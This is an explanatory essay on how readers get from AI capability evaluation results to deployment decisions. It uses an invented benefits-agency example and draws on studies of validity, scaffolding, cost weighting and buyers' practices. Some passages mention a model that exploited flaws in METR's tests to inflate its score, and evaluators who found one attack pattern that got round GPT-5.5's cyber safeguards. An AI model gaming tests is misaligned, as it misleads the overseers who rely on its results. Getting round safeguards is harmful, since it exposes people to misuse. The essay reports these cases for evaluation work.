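# From capability findings to deployment recommendations: how readers make the step and how report wording affects it

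## What a capability finding says and what a deployment recommendation adds

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or simulated office work, then scores the output and reports the results. The companies that build large models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Other people then use the reports to decide whether a hospital or a ministry should use the model, or whether its developer should release it at all. The scores alone are not enough to decide this. Somebody has to get from "the model did this in a test" to "we should use it", and the report's wording may change how readers do that.

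It is hard to say with confidence whether a report's wording changes how readers move from a capability finding to a deployment recommendation. No published experiment appears to have altered only the wording of a capability report and then measured what its readers recommended. The institutes, companies and researchers who have defined these terms wrote guidance and theory, which can show where the two kinds of statement differ but not how often readers confuse them.

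### One result, two sentences

Take an invented example. An agency that pays benefits has 1,000 past claims and an answer key for them. A language model decides 920 of the claims correctly. Caseworkers decide 900 of them correctly. An evaluator could write either of these sentences about the result:

- On 1,000 past benefit claims, the model decided 920 correctly and caseworkers decided 900 correctly.
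- The agency should let the model decide benefit claims.

The sentence with the numbers is a capability finding, a statement of what a model did on stated tasks under stated test conditions. The sentence with "should" is a deployment recommendation, a judgement about whether, or under what conditions, someone should put a model to a given use. A recount could disprove the finding but not the recommendation, because a reader can accept every number and still reject the recommendation. For example, the law may require a human decision, a second caseworker on hard claims might do better than the model, or the model's 80 mistakes might hurt people more than the caseworkers' 100.

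*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployment" broadly, for the release of an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service, including release within the developer's own company. The agency's choice comes later, since it would be adopting a model that somebody else has already released. In the standard risk-management sequence the paper describes, an organisation first estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, then compares the estimate with criteria it set beforehand, and decides on release once it has judged the risk acceptable. Capability scores inform the estimate, along with usage data and incident reports, but the organisation still has to compare the estimate with its criteria and judge whether the risk is acceptable before release.

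A system can meet the user's own performance threshold without settling whether or how to deploy it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a law firm tests an AI system that drafts research memos. After lawyers review the drafts, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses still has a substantive defect. The upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% tolerance that the firm, not a benchmark, had set. Reynolds treats the performance claim as supported but the authorisation as still open. The firm could do without the assistant, use it only for search suggestions, let it draft with line-by-line review, or let it draft with a lighter check. To choose, it has to compare how these policies affect lawyers' time, confidentiality and the errors that reach clients.

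If the firm had also written down "below 3%, we deploy", the recommendation would follow from the test result and that rule together. It would still depend on a value judgement, which somebody made when setting the rule.

Some sentences fall between a capability finding and a deployment recommendation. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim or a conclusion about risk. "The model is accurate enough for benefit decisions" is an assessment, because "enough" brings in a standard that the 1,000 claims did not provide. Since the sentence looks like a description, a reader can miss that word and come close to a recommendation without noticing the added judgement.

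The word "capability" also goes a little beyond what anyone observed. *Position* (2025) asks what a higher score means and argues that evaluators should ground their tests in a theory of capability. Under classical test theory, the simplest theory it covers, a score is average performance, so 92% means that the model got 92% of these claims right. Other theories use the pattern of answers to estimate how well the model has mastered separate skills, which for benefit claims might be reading medical evidence and calculating income. An evaluator can report either, but they are different findings, because a model that scores 92% overall could be weak at one of the skills.

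The same evidence can also support one action but not another. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI products by proposing a record that ties one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. When testers have searched for failures, the people in charge should act on each one the testers verified, but they should not expect the same failure rate in use. If testers found ten wrongful refusals by searching through unusual claims, the agency should fix all ten but should not use them to estimate the error rate in use.

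### Strong results as reasons to deploy and to withhold

A high score counts in favour of using a model when the task is beneficial, but against releasing it, or at least against releasing it without protections, when the task is dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes tests of whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mount serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. In one design, novices attempt simulated versions of the core steps of a weapons project, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success is the model's uplift, meaning how much access to it improves people's performance. Developers' published frameworks tie large uplift to safeguards or limits on release.

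The reversal changes which measurement errors are dangerous. If a poor test understates how well a model decides benefit claims, the agency may pass up a useful tool, but if it understates how well a model helps with a pathogen, the developer may release something it should have held back. This is why the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes drawing out a model's best performance, and why it notes that developers may send too many models for further testing rather than miss a harmful one.

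Recommending a model's release because it did poorly on a dangerous task is a separate step from reporting the result, though readers make it easily. The Forum's report says a developer can show that risk is low by showing that the model lacks an ability experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill. It also warns that the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. A model that fails at devising new biological threats could still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. The finding that a model failed the test therefore supports the conclusion that it is safe to release only if the experts picked the right bottleneck.

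The same score can sometimes be read as a sign of risk or of usefulness. The Forum's 2025 report listed SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, as a sign of how far a model could use tools and write code on its own. A manager choosing a coding assistant could welcome the same high score. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, met with evaluators from other governments and AI companies, and recorded a remark that some evaluations, such as those that run public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. The French institute INESIA, in advice that UK AISI summarises, wants evaluators to be clear at the outset about which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. An author who has done this can tell readers whether a high score is a reason for concern or a reason to use the model, so that they don't have to guess.

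### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Model developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers all write evaluation reports, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests and reports on models it did not develop. The research organisations METR and Apollo do this for OpenAI's models. Government institutes cooperate in an international network of ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

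Developers usually publish their results in a system card, which reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release, or in a shorter model card. Results also appear on leaderboards, in benchmark papers and on company blogs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually can't check a score against a second one. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

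A developer's report can contain both findings and recommendations. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain in the model report why they are going ahead with deployment. The company that measured the model and gains from releasing it then also writes the argument for release. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer for this sort of reason.

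Evaluation reports have varied readers, many of whom have a decision to make. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators (who build models into other software) as users of these reports. In August NIST (2026) added researchers. ISED adds policymakers, regulators and individual consumers. Journalists read the reports to write about them, and company boards often see only someone else's summary. A procurement officer deciding whether to buy and a regulator deciding whether to object may read the same sentence about the 920 claims.

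Language models also process the reports. Reuel and colleagues take part of their data from a system that collects material from benchmark papers and online repositories, uses a language model to turn it into a structured card, and checks the card for factual consistency. Later readers may read only the card, not the paper.

### What an evaluation can test

OpenAI sorts the claims that third parties test into capability elicitation (whether the model can plausibly do something), safeguard performance (how well the protections hold against an attack) and comparison (how different models perform under equivalent conditions). Each type of claim needs its own test set-up. The last column of the table below adapts these types to the invented agency.

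| Claim | Set-up it calls for | Version for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The best tools, prompts and budget that a capable user would reasonably bring | Given the rule book and good instructions, the model can decide claims of this type |
| Controlled comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or standardised tools | Model A decides more of the 1,000 claims correctly than model B |
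| Safeguard robustness | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of adversary | Applicants who hide instructions in their documents cannot get a claim approved |

OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The distinctions still hold up, because the results it cites depend heavily on the set-up, which includes the harness (the software around a model, with its prompts, tools, memory and retries). When British government evaluators raised the token budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. The score at 100 million tokens therefore measures performance at that budget and doesn't firmly establish the most the model could do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4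 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test.

The benefit-claims result does not fit neatly into OpenAI's scheme. It is a comparison, but between a model and people, for whom "equivalent conditions" are harder to arrange. A caseworker may have telephoned the applicant or had eleven minutes per file.

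Capability tests and safeguard tests are easy to confuse because both may involve putting a dangerous request to a model, but a refusal plays opposite roles in them. In a capability test, a refusal hides what the evaluator wants to measure, since the model may know the answer and decline to give it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, for testing only, on the reasoning that a determined attacker could get round the restrictions in the released version. In a safeguard test, the refusal is the protection being tested, and the evaluator tries to break it. British government evaluators who tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards found a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom harness that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. OpenAI observes that if they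 had tried only simple prompts, the result could have supported only a narrower claim about simple prompts.

A deployment decision requires both the capability result and the safeguard result. If a low-refusal version of a model gives expert help with a cyberattack, a regulator cannot infer from that finding alone what a member of the public could get from the released product, which has filters and monitoring. The regulator also cannot infer from a good safeguard result how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. The Forum's report does not cover methods for judging safeguards, so a developer that followed it exactly would still lack the safeguard result that the release decision needs.

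Other kinds of test fall outside OpenAI's scheme. Its post leaves open how third parties should evaluate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). The government institutes' guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers capability tests but not how to interpret their results, and it treats propensity tests and human uplift studies as separate. For the agency, a propensity test could show how often the model invents a reason for refusal when a file is incomplete. An uplift study would compare caseworkers who have the model's advice with caseworkers who do not. If the agency means to keep its caseworkers and give them the model as an adviser, the uplift study would measure that arrangement, whereas the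 920 correct decisions were made by the model alone.

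## List the premises between the finding and the decision

Suppose the benefits agency reads that the model decided 920 of 1,000 past claims correctly, compared with 900 for its caseworkers, and concludes that the model should decide claims from now on. That conclusion depends on at least five bridging premises, which are further claims about the test, the agency's work and the people deciding. Readers can skip these premises without noticing. The research on them is about what a result supports, not how readers react to it.

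| Premise | Evidence it needs | What a capability evaluation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test measures what it claims to measure | Where the answer key came from, which kinds of claim the test covered, whether the model saw the answers in training | Most of it |
| 2. The result carries over to the intended use | A fair sample of current claims, and a trial of the whole system that staff would use | Part of it, if the evaluator tests that system on such a sample |
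| 3. The consequences are acceptable | A count of each kind of error, what each does to people, and a judgement about how much harm to tolerate | The count of errors |
| 4. The alternatives are worse | Results and costs for caseworkers, other models and arrangements that combine them | Results for whichever alternatives the evaluator also tested |
| 5. The decider has the authority to accept the risk | The law, the agency's rules on who may approve what, and the terms of the approval | Nothing |

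A higher score may strengthen the argument that letting a machine make decisions would have good consequences, but it doesn't give an official the legal power to hand those decisions over.

### From the test to the agency's own claims

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A high arithmetic score, for example, is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. They also examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can do so across specialised sciences needs more evidence,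 and the claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. Reaching either of these broader claims from the same score requires more premises.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield an inference I. The most modest inference is from the test items to more items of the same kind. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. With 1,000 randomly drawn claims, the 95% margin of error around the model's 92% is about 1.7 percentage points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error. If the model's training data included published appeal decisions on the same claims,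 part of the score could come from memorization, which won't help with new claims.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from educational testing to support inferences that go beyond more items of the same kind. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions it requires, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. At the agency, one condition is that the answer key is right. If senior caseworkers wrote the key, "920 correct" means the model agreed with them 920 times, and the agency has to decide whether that agreement is what it wants.

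Another condition is that future claims resemble the test claims. The model made 80 mistakes, of which 60 were wrongful refusals and 20 were wrongful approvals. The caseworkers made 100, of which 30 were wrongful refusals and 70 were wrongful approvals. Suppose half of the 1,000 test claims were valid. The model then wrongly refused 12% of valid claims and wrongly approved 4% of invalid ones, compared with 6% and 14% for the caseworkers. If these rates hold but 80% of next year's claims are valid, the model will decide 89.6% of claims correctly and the caseworkers 92.4%, reversing their order in the test.

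A regulator who takes a low score on a test of a dangerous ability as a reason to allow release has to assume that the evaluators drew out at least as much of that ability as an attacker could. A high score does not need this premise because, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, success on a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability. Failure sets no upper bound, they argue, because better tools or more training might have brought success. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could in principle draw out as much as attackers could for misuse by people, for instance by testing versions of a model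 that attackers cannot get, but were not doing so at the time. The lower bound also depends on a sound test. METR, for example, cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 because some of the model's successes had exploited flaws in the test.

### The model and the system around it

Before deploying the model, the agency would write instructions for it, connect it to the rule book and the claimants' files, and decide who checks its output. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, search, tools and interface), and C is the context (users, tasks and oversight). The paper argues that a test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

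In one example, two clinical systems use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both systems, so a hospital could not use it to tell which one handles incomplete questions more safely.

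The argument is about alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend, but it also applies to capability. An agency that gives the model an outdated rule book will get worse decisions than the model made in the test.

Two outside coders compared 16 benchmarks with a list of eight features of interaction to see how much existing tests miss. No benchmark scored whether a model's output helps the user check it, and only one gave any credit for letting the user steer how the model works. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran three models in four set-ups and collected 180 transcripts. In the set-up with instructions to help users verify answers, Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. An agency therefore can't assume that an interface that worked with one model will work with its replacement. The experiment was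 small, with about 15 transcripts per combination of model and set-up, and the coders judged the conversations, not what happened to users afterwards.

One objection is that laboratories can cheaply repeat and compare only model-level tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparability matters and propose to keep it by running every model in the same few set-ups. That would help a buyer choose between models, but the agency would still have to test its own instructions and files.

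Some of the evidence appears only after people start using a system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, list questions managers need to answer, such as whether a tool saves staff time or makes them redo work, whether employees rely on it too much, and who bears the new risks. Usability tests and pilots can answer some of these for one site, and longer studies across many sites can show whether the answers hold elsewhere. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own testing forum, so they have an interest in finding the existing evidence inadequate. Still, past claims could not answer these questions, because caseworkers first decided those claims without the model.

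### What the errors cost and what else the agency could do

Suppose a wrongful refusal, which may leave a family without rent money, counts as 10 units of harm and a wrongful approval counts as 1. A second model has the same accuracy as the first but makes different mistakes.

| Who decides | Correct | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 92% | 60 | 20 | 620 |
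| Caseworkers | 90% | 30 | 70 | 370 |
| Second model | 92% | 10 | 70 | 170 |

The first model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers but can do more harm. If a wrongful refusal does *r* times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the first model's total harm is 60*r* + 20 and the caseworkers' is 30*r* + 70. The totals are equal when *r* is about 1.67. An official who thinks the two errors equally bad should therefore prefer the first model, and one who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad should prefer the caseworkers, even though they agree on every number in the test. The second model does less harm than the caseworkers at any ratio, because it makes the same number of wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals.

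The evaluator can count the errors, but the 10 and the 1 have to come from somewhere else. Srivastava's *R-BED* framework (2026), which he says nobody has yet validated, separates a failure from the harm it may cause. For one kind of failure in a given system, the expected loss is the probability of the failure, times the probability that it leads to harm despite the safeguards, times the average severity of that harm. The claims test helps estimate the first factor. To estimate the others, the agency would have to know how many wrongly refused claimants appeal, how long they wait and what happens to them meanwhile. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs when nothing fails, such as a correct decision in a letter the claimant can't read.

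Organisations can reasonably disagree about how much each kind of failure matters. When evidence is missing, a security team may prefer an AI agent that stops, while people reviewing a company before a purchase may prefer one that gives a partial answer and marks the gaps. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), which tests agents that lack permission to see some of the relevant documents, gives several scores because a single score would hide the difference between these behaviours.

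The claims test compared the model with only one alternative. The agency could also let the first model approve claims by itself and pass every refusal to a caseworker. If caseworkers corrected half of its 60 wrongful refusals and changed nothing else, the cost would fall to 320, below the caseworkers' 370, before counting their time. Nobody has tested whether they would correct that many. They might trust the model and correct very few.

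Even a favourable comparison does not establish who may act on it. Srivastava treats an authorisation as a decision by a named authority, for a limited period and with conditions. A team leader who has seen the second model's result of 170 may still lack the power to approve that model. An evaluator can report who commissioned the test but cannot give that person the authority to approve the model.

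### When the same evidence calls for different actions

The two models with 92% accuracy illustrate a general problem. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) describes a benchmark as a function E that gives the evidence about each candidate, and the right action for each candidate as another function, D. The evidence settles the action only if the right action is the same for all candidates with the same evidence. In symbols, this condition means that D = φ ∘ E for some function φ, so someone who knew only the evidence could work out what to do. The paper calls a group of candidates with identical evidence a fiber. A fiber is mixed if its members require different actions.

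At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, an agency choosing between a model and its caseworkers should reject the first model and adopt the second. If the agency knows only that each model is "92% correct", the two belong to a mixed fiber, because the same finding describes a model it should reject and one it should adopt. A leaderboard rank or an error rate calculated from the same accuracy figure would not help, since it would be the same for both. The number of wrongful refusals would settle the comparison of costs, because a model with 80 mistakes costs less than the caseworkers if at most 32 of those mistakes are wrongful refusals.

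Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on simulations, toxicology, materials science and image recognition, but not on language models. In one simulation, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time contained 94.98% of the values that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the values that mattered for deployment. Intervals that allowed for what the benchmark had missed contained 94.91% of the deployment values. Even with no benchmark error, the evidence was enough to choose an action for only 45.4% of candidates in the hardest setting. In another simulation, the model with the lowest benchmark error provided enough evidence to choose an action for 6 of its top 100 candidates, while a less accurate model did so for all 100.

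The public data sets had similar gaps. In Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemicals, Mansouri and Arai used seven tests as the evidence and based the action on the result of another, SR-p53. They report that 97.9% of the groups of chemicals with the same evidence contained different SR-p53 results. For image classifiers, the evidence left a median of 22.7% of claims about robustness to corrupted images unsettled, and in a search for quantum materials, it left 43 of 187 candidates unsettled. In two collections of materials, Matbench Discovery and JARVIS, a predicted energy settled the action for a median of 0% of candidates. The zeros depend partly on how coarsely the researchers grouped similar predictions. When they instead compared each material with its ten nearest neighbours, the medians rose to about 25% and 27%.

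They also tested a remedy, "certify-then-acquire", which makes an immediate decision only when enough past cases with the same evidence all called for the same action. Otherwise, it requires the missing measurement first. In Tox21, 1.19% of decisions were false without the remedy and 0.027% with it. In JARVIS, the remedy cut the share of false decisions from 20.3% to 0.128%. These are large improvements, but the rule decided only 0.66% of the Tox21 chemicals and 2.46% of the JARVIS materials immediately. For nearly all the others, it measured what the decision depended on, which was bound to remove most errors.

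The remedy is worth using only if the extra measurement costs little enough compared with a false decision. It was worth using in JARVIS when a measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a false decision, and in Tox21 when it cost less than 1.18% as much.

The choice of measurement matters too. In a smaller JARVIS test, adding one measurement settled 72.0% of cases, with 0.54% false decisions. Adding a measurement similar to the original benchmark settled 15.1%, with 3.69% false decisions. The first measurement had a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome that decided the action, so its better result is unsurprising. This gives the agency a reason to look for evidence close to the harm it fears, such as a count of wrongful refusals, before it runs the model on another general benchmark.

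The formal condition holds for any subject because it follows from the definitions. The percentages apply to these data sets and the researchers' way of grouping cases, so they don't show how often a language-model benchmark fails to settle a deployment decision.

### A law firm's seven steps

The evidence for a deployment often comes from several studies by different people, and someone has to combine them. Reynolds examines when the combined findings justify a conclusion, using a constructed case about testing a law firm's assistant that drafts research memos. He calls the problem projectibility, meaning whether a result justifies a particular conclusion about cases nobody has observed. His main point is that two well-supported findings do not automatically support a conclusion drawn by combining them.

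For example, suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in an assistant's drafts. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable, because neither finding measures how often the assistant's search misses a controlling case. If it misses one on 20% of requests and nothing in the draft shows the omission, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Reynolds cites a real test by Magesh and colleagues (2025) of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vendors had advertised tools of this kind as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because they searched legal databases, but both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

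A chain can also fail when the studies cover the same systems, requests and outcomes. Call the benchmark result B, the quality of the draft D and the quality of the memo after review Z. To predict the final memo from the benchmark, the firm needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible draft outcomes d. A study of review usually gives P(Z | D), which ignores the benchmark score. The firm can use it only if that score says nothing more about the success of review once the firm knows the quality of the draft. If high-scoring systems tend to omit cases and low-scoring ones tend to invent citations, lawyers may miss more of the errors from the best systems.

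In the constructed case, the firm tests the assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The assistant drafts every memo twice, the second time with irrelevant cases added to its search results, and different lawyers review the two drafts. The firm can then use the results to check some of the steps between the developer's benchmark and its own decision.

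| Step | Result in the constructed case |
|---|---|
| 1. From the benchmark questions to further questions of the same kind | Depends on the developer's evidence |
| 2. From the benchmark to drafts for the firm's requests | Unresolved, because the firm tested only one system |
| 3. From drafts to memos after lawyers' review | Supported for termination clauses with ordinary search |
| 4. From ordinary search to search with irrelevant cases added | Unresolved for termination clauses |
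| 5. From termination clauses to notice periods | Defeated |
| 6. From the current version to a later one | Unresolved, because the firm tested no later version |
| 7. From defects and review costs to authorisation | Open |

With ordinary search, review cut defective memos on termination clauses from 38 to 1, but it cut those on notice periods only from 52 to 18 and missed two citations that led nowhere. "A lawyer will check it" was therefore a good premise for termination clauses but not for notice periods. When irrelevant cases were added to the search results, 2 of the 200 final memos on termination clauses were defective. The upper confidence bound on the defect rate was 3.11%, just over the firm's 3% tolerance, so the firm could not claim that the assistant handles irrelevant search results.

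These numbers are invented to show how the audit works and don't describe a real assistant. The case still shows that a deployer can learn a lot without settling what the underlying model can do in general. The firm's test measures the reviewed memos directly, without relying on the developer's benchmark. The developer could not have run this test because it doesn't know the firm's requests or how the firm's lawyers review the memos. But the firm depends on the developer to tell it when the model changes.

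Even for termination clauses, where the evidence is good, the firm still has to decide which uses to authorise.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

A manager could object that nobody ever has all this evidence, so an agency that waits for it will never deploy anything. Keeping the caseworkers is also a decision, and it costs 370 per 1,000 claims. If the second model is available and performs as it did in the test, waiting for more evidence adds an avoidable cost of 200 for every 1,000 claims that caseworkers decide in the meantime.

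This is a good objection to requiring that evidence settle the action completely, a standard that the materials data almost never met. Mansouri and Arai also give a looser condition, under which an action is good enough if, for every candidate that fits the evidence, its loss exceeds the best action's by no more than a chosen amount. Suppose the agency knows the caseworkers' results but knows only the model's accuracy, 92%. The total loss from the model's 80 mistakes could be anywhere from 80, if all were wrongful approvals, to 800, if all were wrongful refusals. Adopting the model could lead to a loss up to 430 greater than keeping the caseworkers, and keeping them could lead to a loss up to 290 greater than adopting it. An agency that wants to limit the worst case should keep the caseworkers for now and ask the evaluator for the number of wrongful refusals, which the evaluator can get by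 sorting the 80 mistakes by type.

When other evidence is harder to get, the agency can make a smaller decision. For a firm that cannot afford the full study, Reynolds suggests auditing some closed files, running the assistant beside ordinary work without using its output, and logging incidents. This supports a narrower authorisation that records rare failures and untested conditions as unresolved. The agency could decide in advance what would end a trial, then let the model approve simple claims for three months and send everything else to caseworkers. Srivastava adds that evidence should have an expiry date, and that a change to one component should reopen only the evidence that depends on it. Neither he nor Reynolds has shown that agencies or firms decide better this way.

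So the agency can go ahead while a premise about transfer or consequences is uncertain, if it limits the harm that would follow if the premise were false. Limiting the harm doesn't make up for a missing legal power. If the law requires an official to decide every refusal, letting the model refuse claims in a three-month trial is as unlawful as letting it do so permanently, although the agency may still be free to let the model approve claims.

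## Know how readers use evaluation results

The benefits agency's managers would need all five premises to conclude from 920 correct decisions that they should deploy the model. Studies of people who choose AI systems suggest that readers check these premises unevenly. Some experienced practitioners distrust a good score and run their own tests, while members of the public may draw broad conclusions from a single answer. These studies provide more evidence about how readers use results than about how an author's wording affects readers.

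### Practitioners compare with scores and decide with other evidence

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, three in policy and eight in product development, including a nurse and a venture capitalist. All had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them.

The interviewees agreed that a benchmark could show whether one model did better than another. That was often enough in research. One team leader said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product development and policy also had to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. An AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. He didn't know whether a firm should rely on those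 models or wait until they reached 95% or 99%. He added that if people score 60% on the same questions, the models are doing very well. He needed premises about consequences and alternatives, which the score doesn't include.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a deployment but a high score doesn't guarantee one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A scientist who worked on a product described his team's late nights fixing the model before release after scores fell. He also said that he got "very nervous" when people told him a model was launchable because of a benchmark, so some of the people around him were evidently recommending deployment directly from benchmark results.

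But the evidence for this asymmetry is thin. One software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Several of the stories about bad scores involve developing a model, not a customer deciding whether to use one. The researchers tagged 14 passages in which a benchmark influenced a decision, 10 in which it directly determined one and 2 in which it had no influence, but a single interviewee could account for several passages. People may also describe themselves to university researchers as more careful than they are.

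When the task is useful, it makes sense to give a model's failure more weight than its success. A model that can't decide past claims probably can't decide new ones, but a model that can may still fail on new claims. The same habit would mislead a regulator reading about a dangerous capability, because failing to show such a capability proves less than showing it, as Barnett and Thiergart argued.

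Many interviewees tested models themselves to make up for the differences between benchmarks and the job they needed done. Some built private benchmarks from their own data, and one company examined outputs by hand because the changes it cared about were too subtle for an automatic score to detect. Interviewees trusted a public score more when the test was close to the job. Speech recognition developers accepted the word error rate because they want the system to get the words right. A doctoral student working on medical models had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic.

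These readers were checking whether the result held for their own use, and they had the skill and data to do it. But the scientist who got nervous about launches said his team rarely reported just one number, which drove the developers "nuts" because they wanted a single number to improve.

### Public buyers may have no result to interpret

Officials who buy AI for a city or county often start with what the vendor tells them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote the form, and more than 300 public bodies use it. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 completed forms.

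Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number with little detail, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public data set. Vendors were better at describing what their product was for, and 16 forms got the top mark for that on a three-point scale.

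These forms contain no capability finding for an official to misinterpret, so a recommendation to buy has to rest on something else. The officials mentioned security and quality certificates, which cover a company's general practices but not how its model behaves. A finance specialist said they cared only about how a system solved the problem, not how it was programmed. An AI programme manager, by contrast, was always thinking about the training data and the risks to women and people of colour.

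When asked about performance, some vendors answered with a business benefit. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". This is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how many of the reports are correct. If a vendor told the benefits agency that its model cuts the time per claim from 40 minutes to 5, the agency would still know nothing about the 60 wrongful refusals.

Vendors said little partly because they feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests, and partly because those who had built on another company's model often didn't know what data had trained it. Officials learned more when they used the form to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it handled bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an official could follow up by asking what the reviewers do. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor who gave an imperfect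 but honest answer because they trusted that the question wasn't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rely on the form for rigorous technical evaluation.

The study doesn't follow the purchases, so it can't show whether agencies that received performance results chose differently from those that didn't. The researchers also volunteered with the Coalition and recruited partly from its members, who have probably thought about AI more than most local officials. If so, other buyers may ask even fewer questions.

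### People expect a model to find hard what they find hard

When readers get a result, they have to guess how the model will do on tasks that the test didn't include. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that readers judge a model much as they would a person. We expect someone who solves a hard equation to be able to add, and someone who can't add to fail at the equation. They call applying these expectations to AI "human projection".

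Their model of it has two parts. The first is a function *p*(θ, δ), the chance that someone of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ. This chance rises with ability and falls with difficulty, and success separates strong performers from weak ones more sharply on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. A correct answer to an easy problem is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the strong student, but a correct answer to a hard one is 6 times as likely. Failure separates the students more sharply on easy problems, where a wrong answer is 4 times as likely to come from the weak student, compared with 2.25 times on hard ones.

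The second part is the projection itself. A reader can't observe how difficult a task is for the AI, so the reader's estimate mixes in how difficult it is for people:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

When λ is 0 the reader judges the AI correctly, and when λ is 1 the reader treats it as a person.

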